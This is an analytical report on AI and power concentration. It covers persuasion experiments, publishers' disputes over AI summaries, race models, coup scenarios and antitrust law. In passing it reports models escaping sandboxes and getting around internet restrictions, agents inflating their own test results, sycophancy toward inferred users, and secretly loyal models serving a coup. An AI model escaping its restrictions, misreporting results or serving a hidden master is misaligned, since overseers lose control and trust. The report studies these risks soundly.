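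Researchers had similar worries about search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that gave higher rankings to pages favoring one candidate for some people and to pages favoring the opponent for others. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without the voters noticing.

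That percentage is relative, so the shift in votes is smaller than it sounds. If 50 of 100 undecided voters favored a candidate at first, a 20% increase would bring the number to 60. If one voter in ten is undecided, the candidate gains one percentage point in the whole electorate, which is still enough to decide a close election.

The main criticism was that the experiments were unrealistic. The American participants read about an Australian election, so they knew little about the candidates. They saw one set of search results in one sitting, without the news, advertising and family discussions of a real campaign, and stated their preference right afterward. The Indian experiment used real voters during a real election, which answers the objection about unfamiliar candidates but not the others.

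Later work has examined real search results. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used bots to collect more than 4,300 pages of results before European and American elections, along with 205 chatbot answers. An audit like this can find a slant, but it can't show whether the slant changed anyone's vote.

### How far one conversation can move opinions

An AI assistant can respond to a person's objections, which a page in search results can't do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with fixed messages written by the same models. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people's agreement with political statements by 2.94 points more on a 100-point scale than its fixed messages did, a 41% larger effect. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

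*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first, people in Britain rated a policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI by 12.9.

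The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, so opinion surveys may predict people's actions poorly.

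In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to a politically slanted assistant. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without revealing which. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The researchers measured these changes right after the conversation.

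Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) assigned warnings at random and found that telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive. This is better evidence, and it suggests that suspicion offers some protection, although the conversations were about economic misconceptions rather than elections.

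### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in most of these studies had agreed to discuss a political topic, whereas in everyday use somebody has to bring it up. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant, and some had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

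Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about payments of $1,500 a month, as votes in a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

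The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions that did occur were short and had little effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue changed their minds no more than others did.

The tenfold gap between the two methods probably exaggerates the lasting difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, while many of the covert messages were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 0.14 would remain after a month, roughly four times the covert result.

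These figures make the small assistant in the imaginary election look less dangerous. A covert shift of 1 point among its 200,000 users is 2,000 votes, well short of the 10,000 needed. To reach 10,000 with a shift of 21 points, it would have to hold openly persuasive conversations with about 48,000 users, nearly a quarter of the total, shortly before they voted, and someone would probably notice.

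An assistant used by half of the state's voters could move 20,000 votes with the same 1-point shift, enough to change the winner. So a large market share makes quiet influence more dangerous, even though influence and market power are different. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, so the shift in a real election may be smaller than 1 point. But they changed only the assistant's instructions, and a developer could also train a model to be more persuasive.

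### What AI summaries do to source sites

Composed answers also affect the sites that supply the information. In the study of Google users' clicks, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them more often for simple questions that would have led to few clicks anyway.

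Wikipedia offers a better comparison, because many articles exist in several languages and Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States first, in May 2024. The averages in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) show that monthly search traffic to English articles was 16% lower from May to December than in the five months before. Traffic to matching German and French articles fell by 11% and 12%. The extra drop of 4 to 5 percentage points in English traffic roughly estimates the effect of AI Overviews, though English-speaking readers may also have adopted ChatGPT faster.

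Assistants send people to other websites less often than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that people on American desktop computers visited other sites after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Many ChatGPT sessions involve writing or coding, where people don't expect a link. But sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, and people used conventional search engines less after they adopted ChatGPT. If publishers earn less from reporting, they will eventually produce less of it for assistants to draw on.

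### The dispute over publishers' content

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that publishers were "between a rock and a hard place." A control called Google Extended let them stop Google from using their pages to train its foundation models or ground the Gemini app's answers, but it didn't cover AI Overviews. To stay out of those, a publisher had to block Google's crawler altogether and risk disappearing from search.

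Judge Mehta nevertheless refused to order a separate opt-out for each product, which he considered unrelated to Google's violation. He also refused to ban exclusive content deals between Google and publishers. The plaintiffs hadn't identified any such deals, and Google's economist testified that "everybody's working with everybody else."

British regulators had more freedom to act because they can set rules for a company with entrenched market power without showing that it broke the law. On June 3, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of the fine-tuning of its models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links, and it has nine months to comply with the order. A second CMA order, on June 17, requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including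 in AI Overviews. Google has until mid-December to comply. The second order comes closer to regulating influence over information, though the CMA adopted it to protect businesses that depend on search.

Google introduced a worldwide opt-out on the day of the first British order. The European Commission had been investigating since December 2025 whether Google used publishers' content without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse, and whether its access to that content disadvantaged rival AI developers (SCL, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, 2025). In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the new opt-out (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, 2026).

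Many publishers may decide not to opt out of Google's AI answers. A newspaper that opts out loses visibility at the top of the page, and Google can often answer the same question from another newspaper's story. Opting out gives a publisher bargaining power only if many others do the same or if it has reporting that nobody else can match.

Some publishers therefore want payment as well. A French press association has asked the national competition authority to require it (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Five French publisher groups have also complained to the Commission, which can impose fines of up to 10% of global revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). On October 8, Turkey issued an interim order that lets news sites leave Google's AI features while staying in search and entitles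 them to terms that reflect the value of their content (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*).

### Whether more competitors would help

Competition lets people switch to another assistant. During the South Africa episode, Grok's users could open ChatGPT or Claude and get an answer without the inserted claims. Competition also makes a slant easier to spot, because people can compare several assistants' answers to the same question.

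Comparing answers works well only if the assistants make different mistakes. Suppose three assistants each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of questions. If they all rely on the same misleading web pages, they could be wrong together on as many as 10%, and asking all three would make the user more confident in the wrong answers.

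Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found this kind of agreement in Japan. During the 2026 lower house election, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend parties to invented voters, and collected 36,300 responses. When a voter's profile included left-leaning positions, the models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions. Saying that the voter opposed amending the constitution raised the chance of this recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The same pattern later appeared in four models more powerful than these, including one from Anthropic.

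When a profile included no political positions, three of the five models most often recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party, so the models had no general preference for the left. Miyazaki and Hall's explanation is that the Communist Party's website and newspaper are free to read, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' crawlers. The models also often classified the party newspaper as independent journalism. Miyazaki and Hall inferred this explanation from the pages the models cited. If they are right, the publishers' opt-out has a drawback, because political parties and advocacy groups will gladly supply the material for AI answers when newspapers withdraw.

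Shared training data and methods could have a similar effect. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested three models before the 2024 US presidential election and found that all three favored Joe Biden and moved participants toward him. A fourth competitor with a similar model would have added little variety.

Competition may also reward flattery. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models the same political questions while changing only who seemed to be asking. The answers shifted substantially when the user appeared to be a conservative Republican. Training on human approval is one likely cause. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that, past some point, optimizing a model for people's judgments reduces the quality those judgments were meant to measure.

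A developer that fears losing users has a reason to tell them they are right. But no experiment has shown that competition causes flattery, and a monopolist that trained on the same ratings could have the same problem. Some customers will pay for accuracy, especially businesses that lose money when an answer is wrong.

Users seem to dislike being pushed to change their views. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose assistant covertly argued with them rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the study as other participants. Competition may therefore restrain a developer that pushes users toward views they don't hold, but it may do little to restrain one whose assistant confirms what they already believe.

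Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by checking whether an assistant's answers to the same prompts become more political. Developers already run their own tests. OpenAI, for example, writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic asks its models to argue opposing sides. Both tests use single questions, so they can miss a slant that appears later in a conversation. Models also adjust their answers to who seems to be asking, so an auditor who always writes like a researcher will mostly see the answers that researchers get.

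## Whether fewer or more frontier developers would be safer

Competition makes a slanted assistant easier to notice, but it may also push developers to train and release powerful systems before testing them properly. People who agree that AI could be very dangerous therefore disagree about whether having more or fewer companies at the frontier would be safer.

People who want more frontier developers usually fear power concentration, where a few people control important decisions and nobody else can check or reverse what they do. Those who want fewer usually fear a race between developers.

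### Power that costs customers nothing

A developer could sell an excellent assistant for $5 a month while keeping a much better model to itself, using it to find flaws in other countries' software, trade on financial markets and plan lobbying campaigns. Customers would get a good product at a low price and have nothing to complain about, but nobody outside the company could match the better model, inspect it, or even be sure it exists.

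Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, described a political version of this to the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, people are getting rich and vote for whoever offers them the most, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes something similar inside government, where officials still sign the orders but AI infrastructure determines which options they have. The paper considers this kind of gradual consolidation probably more plausible than a coup.

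Concentration alone doesn't prove that a disaster will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a convincing account has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar tried to give such an account in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Their argument depends on three premises:

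1. Seizing power now takes the cooperation of many people, and capable AI could replace them.
2. Only a few people inside a company or government may have access to the most capable systems.
3. Outsiders may not notice what those people are doing in time to stop them.

Coups have failed before because people refused to cooperate. In August 1991, hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet Union but failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated weapons and an automated civil service might obey whoever controlled them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power. Davidson and his co-authors worry about secret loyalties. A developer could train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve its buyers, then sell it to ministries and armies.

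But today's AI mostly replaces people who work at computers, and soldiers and police officers are still human. Plotters would also have to trust their AI. The agents in Epoch AI's research test knowingly inflated their own results, and it would be reckless to rely on agents like these in a coup. This objection will weaken if AI becomes more reliable. It also isn't very reassuring, because an AI that escaped the plotters' control could be as dangerous as the plotters.

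There is already good evidence that developers keep stronger models to themselves. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A developer can't withhold everything, because it needs customers to help pay for chips, but it could sell its second-best model and keep the best one for its own use. Still, secrecy by itself doesn't put anyone far ahead, because competitors have unreleased models too. To get far ahead, a developer would probably need AI to speed up its research much more than it seems to have done so far.

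Employees are most likely to notice a plot, and some already speak out. On leaving Anthropic in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." But a company that automated its research would need fewer employees, so fewer people would know what it was doing. Hadshar also told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that checks and balances were developed to work at human speeds and might not carry over to AI. The search case took nearly four years just to reach a liability ruling, which would be far too slow.

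If all three premises hold, having several developers with comparable systems would help, because each could expose or resist another's attempt to take control. But this mainly protects against a takeover by a company. Having more developers would not weaken a president who could give orders to every developer in the country, or the commander of an army that bought systems from all of them.

### A simple model of a race

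The case for fewer developers often starts with the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

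A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity," which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing. The result depends on what the teams know about one another. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1. A team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when capabilities range only from 0 to 2, but skill matters much more when they range from 0 to 10.

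| What each team knows | Range 0–2, two teams | Range 0–2, five teams | Range 0–10, two teams | Range 0–10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

*Chance of disaster*

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

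When every team's capability is public, the winner's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-best team. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety level only to 0.3. Above that, a rival that took no precautions could beat it.

The number of teams therefore matters less than the gap between the top two. Suppose four developers have capabilities of 2, 1.9, 1 and 0.4. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it takes almost no precautions. Closing the two weakest developers wouldn't change that, but merging the top two would leave a gap of at least 1, enough for complete safety. Splitting the leader into two equal companies would reduce safety to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, but in this version of the model at most two of them would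 affect the leader's choice.

The model is a simplification in which teams compete for one prize, choose their safety level once, and never improve a product by taking precautions. It assumes that losing teams can't cause a disaster, although a developer can do damage with an AI system it is only testing. It also ignores what the winner does with its AI, so a company that built a perfectly controllable system and used it to take over a country would count as a success. Because that kind of misuse is the main danger of having fewer developers, the model can't show that fewer would be safer overall.

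### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careless team faces no penalty unless it causes a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies a race with many rounds, in which careless developers move faster but may be found out and lose all their customers. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless developer that is twice as fast as a careful rival would get two-thirds of the market instead of half. But if its chance of being found out is more than 25%, it can expect to earn less than it would by being careful, before counting the cost of precautions. Inspectors or journalists could therefore make a race safer by exposing carelessness, without reducing the number of developers.

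*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes winning less valuable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants took more risks when they were behind. A bigger lead might therefore make the leader more careful while its pursuers take more risks.

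More recent theory is divided. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that would both suffer from a disaster race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to hold back.

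That last result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance about capabilities is safest, probably because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns it has a close rival can only respond by cutting safety. Companies that compete repeatedly can agree to slow down and watch whether the other does too, but only if they know what the other has built. Real developers are closer to this repeated competition, so openness about capabilities probably helps more than the older model implies.

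*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into impatience for the benefits, indifference to the harm a disaster would do to others, and the desire to beat a competitor. A monopolist would have no competitor to beat, but it could still be impatient and ignore the risk to the public.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. The new security work had brought "great cost and delays," and monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being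 monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

On September 20, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this couldn't happen, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

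These decisions fit poorly with the simplest version of the racing argument. Google's best model was level with OpenAI's on one index that September. In the racing model, a leading developer takes no precautions when a rival is level with it, but OpenAI took some. It may have done so partly because its own accidents would hurt it long before anyone won the race. Reputation probably mattered too. After Anthropic also paused some training, Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety as they prepared to sell shares to the public.

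But there is also evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models became too powerful for it to control, citing the danger of pausing while others carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing its first pause. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is shorter than the three to six months by which DeepSeek said it trailed the leaders in April, but it could be longer than OpenAI's lead over Google or Anthropic.

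Nobody can tell from these events how long OpenAI would have paused with one competitor, or with ten. Most of what is known also comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the pauses as responsible. The pauses show that a company in close competition can slow down for a few weeks after a public failure, but not that it could pause for longer without one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and cheap open models

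In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything as capable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Yet OpenAI released the nearly comparable GPT-5.5 also in April, and in June Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, with added safeguards.

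People who want fewer developers can say that Anthropic used its lead well and that the benefit ended sooner because of a competitor. People who fear concentration can reply that one company decided, by its own rules, who would get an exceptionally powerful hacking tool. Both points are right. The episode doesn't show how much harm the delay prevented, or whether another company would have been as restrained.

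By autumn, attackers had easy access to AI. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

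This supports the worry about wider access, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. It is weaker evidence against having many developers. One company that publishes its model can supply any attacker, while ten that keep theirs private and check their customers might supply very few. Attackers can also get unpublished models through illegal resale. And because older defenses still worked, we can infer little from the attacks about what would happen if a model as capable as Mythos became free to download.

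### Why the number of developers is a poor guide

In the racing model, a big lead gives a company time to be careful, but in the argument about seizing power, the same lead leaves everyone else unable to resist. The safety of a big lead therefore depends heavily on what the leader does with its time and whether anyone can make it use that time well.

Whether fewer or more developers would be safer depends on how accountable they are, and accountability can be strong or weak with any number of developers. A single developer whose strongest systems outsiders could inspect, and whose training a regulator could stop, might be safer than five that allowed no outside inspection. At present, frontier developers "largely set their own rules," as OpenAI's policy chief wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*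 announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outsiders usually get less access than this, but OpenAI chose to grant it. A developer that wanted to misuse its systems could choose not to invite anyone, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that powerful people may remove safeguards when they become inconvenient.

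Coordination is harder with more developers. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three companies and 60% with ten. National rivalry makes agreement harder still. According to Curi and colleagues, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

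In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and proposed safety standards that all the developers would share. Shared standards would suit OpenAI because they would also bind its rivals. They are still more promising than merging the leading developers, because they could relieve some of the pressure to race without putting the best systems under one owner. They would need outside enforcement, and competition law may limit what the companies can agree among themselves.

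On this evidence, neither cutting the number of frontier developers nor increasing it would reliably make AI safer. A merger between top developers would put the leader under less pressure to rush but leave fewer companies able to match it, and a breakup would have the opposite effects. Outside inspection and the power to stop a dangerous project would reduce the risks of both rushed development and concentrated power, and neither requires a particular number of companies.

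### Why the search case says little about internal use

The search case was about a product for the public, so the court could measure Google's power by its share of queries and the prices advertisers paid.

A model that a developer uses only internally has no price or market share, and it doesn't depend on phone makers to carry it or make it the default. Its owner could gain a great deal of power without excluding competitors, so a court looking for monopolization might have nothing to examine. The search judgment regulates how Google distributes its AI products, but not how its researchers use an unreleased version of Gemini.

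The closest connection is financial, because Google's search profits help pay for the computing power such a model would run on, and Mehta found that unlawful contracts had protected some of those profits. But even if his order worked perfectly and Google lost half its searches to competitors, the public would still know no more about what the company's best AI systems can do or who decides how to use them.

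## What competition law can and cannot do about concentrated AI

A monopolization case like the one against Google is about what a company has already done to its competitors. Competition authorities can also act earlier, by blocking mergers or forbidding agreements between rivals. In Britain and the European Union, they can set rules for a large technology company even if it hasn't broken any law.

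| Tool | What triggers it | What it can order | Speed so far | Power it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolization law | Monopoly power in a defined market, kept by excluding rivals | Bans on conduct, access for rivals, sale of a business | Five years to a judgment in search | Markets |
| Merger control | A purchase, or enough influence over another company | Blocking the deal or attaching conditions | Usually months | Markets, and technology if leading developers want to merge |
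| Rules set in advance | Size and an entrenched position | Access, data sharing, fair ranking | Six months to spell out a duty, then up to two years to carry it out | Markets, and to some extent information |
| Law on agreements | A deal between competitors that restricts competition | Fines, damages, an end to the agreement | Years, though fear of a case deters companies at once | Markets |

### Why a monopolist can usually refuse to share

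A common worry about a dominant AI developer is that it will keep something to itself, such as its best model. American monopolization law does little to prevent this because it rarely requires a company to deal with its competitors.

The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2004. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 law required it to let competitors use the network. A law firm that bought phone service from AT&T complained that Verizon was deliberately slow to fill competitors' orders. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act and was a matter for telephone regulators. It reasoned that companies would have less reason to build valuable things if they had to share them, that judges are bad at setting prices and terms, and that forcing competitors to negotiate could help them collude.

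The Court left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen, Colorado. The owner of three of the town's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell tickets to its rival, even at full price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to hurt the rival.

Few disputes in AI would fit the Aspen exception. Google's refusal to supply OpenAI with search results in 2024 didn't end an existing arrangement. Anthropic did end one in June 2025, when it cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. But Anthropic had nothing like a monopoly, and it had an ordinary reason not to supply a competitor. The exception is even less likely to cover a developer that has never sold its best model to anyone.

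Judge Mehta could make Google share data only because he had already found that it broke the law. His December 2025 opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) repeats *Trinko*'s warning against any duty to deal that a court can't "adequately and reasonably supervise." But it also applies an older rule that courts resolve doubts about the remedy against the monopolist once a violation has been proved, an advantage the government gained five years into the case.

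### How social media changed during *FTC v. Meta*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020. It said Meta had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking," meaning apps for keeping up with friends, by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed both purchases.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that the market described in the complaint no longer existed, if it ever had. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Most of the rest goes to videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. TikTok reached the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there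 by early 2025. With TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta's share was too low for a monopoly.

Judge Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove Meta was currently a monopolist, because the statute that lets the agency seek injunctions covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The Justice Department sued Google under a different statute, and the evidence in that case mostly predated ChatGPT. So the FTC lost because the market had changed, whereas in the Google case the changes affected only the remedy.

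The decision isn't final. In May 2026 the FTC told the appeals court that Boasberg should have considered whether Meta was a monopoly at the time the agency sued, and more than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In October the agency was still asking the court to revive the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

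A case against an AI developer could go wrong in the same way. If a government had sued OpenAI based on its estimated 85% share in December 2024, the case would probably still have been years from trial in June 2026, when another measure put ChatGPT's share below half. OpenAI's lawyers would cite the lower figure, even though the two measures aren't comparable.

A monopoly is also harder to prove when the product is free. Meta doesn't charge for its apps, so the FTC argued that it had made them worse by adding more ads. Boasberg found that both the apps and the ads had improved. AI assistants have also been improving every few months, and a court might doubt that more competition would have made them improve faster. Meta's high profits didn't prove a monopoly either, since good management or a lucky investment could explain them. If an AI developer spends more than it earns, a plaintiff couldn't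 point to high profits at all.

Boasberg looked at what people did when an app suddenly became unavailable, as when Meta's services failed in 2021 or India banned TikTok. ChatGPT's outages could provide similar evidence for AI. If most users waited for ChatGPT to come back, that would suggest they didn't consider Claude or Gemini a good substitute, at least for a few hours.

### Reviews of partnerships and hiring deals

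Merger control applies even when a company has done nothing wrong. In the United States, the government only has to show that a purchase may substantially reduce competition, and companies must report large deals before completing them.

The cloud companies' investments in AI developers raised the question of what counts as a merger. Britain's test is among the broadest. Its competition authority, the CMA, can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company, even if the investor owns far less than half of it. Yet none of the AI investments the CMA examined led to an in-depth investigation.

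| Deal | CMA's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Outside its powers, May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | A merger, but with a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside its powers, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Outside its powers, November 2024 | No material influence |
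| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside its powers, March 2025 | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

The CMA took about 15 months to reach its OpenAI decision, a long time for a preliminary question. It thought Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether that influence had since increased. The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In the United States, the FTC studied the partnerships but didn't challenge them.

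In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license the startup's technology. Inflection remained a separate company, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the deal as a merger because a team and its know-how can make up a business. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and put little competitive pressure on Microsoft.

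The Commission also thought the Inflection deal was a merger, but it was too small for EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in an unrelated case, that states can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The FTC reportedly looked into whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid merger notification, but it doesn't appear to have brought a case.

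Google has since made similar deals with the startups Character.AI and Windsurf. Authorities could treat more of these deals as mergers, but they would have to be careful not to stop skilled people from changing jobs, which is one of the main ways that weaker developers catch up. A rule against hiring whole teams makes sense for a company as large as Microsoft, but not for a startup that hires from such a company.

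Merger control also depends on predictions about young companies. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory had almost no products and no market share to measure. Merger control doesn't apply to a developer that grows without buying other companies, as OpenAI mostly has.

Merger control most clearly affects power over AI when two leading developers want to combine. Authorities would probably try to stop OpenAI from merging with Anthropic in order to protect customers. They would give little weight to a claim that the merged company could be more careful, unless the companies could show how customers would benefit.

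### British and European rules for the largest platforms

Since January 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements on the company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching them. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on October 10, 2025, after a nine-month investigation. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search page, but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. Later that month, the CMA gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms.

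The requirements on publishers and fair ranking followed in June 2026. The first of these will take effect a little over two years after the investigation began, less than half the time the American search case took to reach a judgment.

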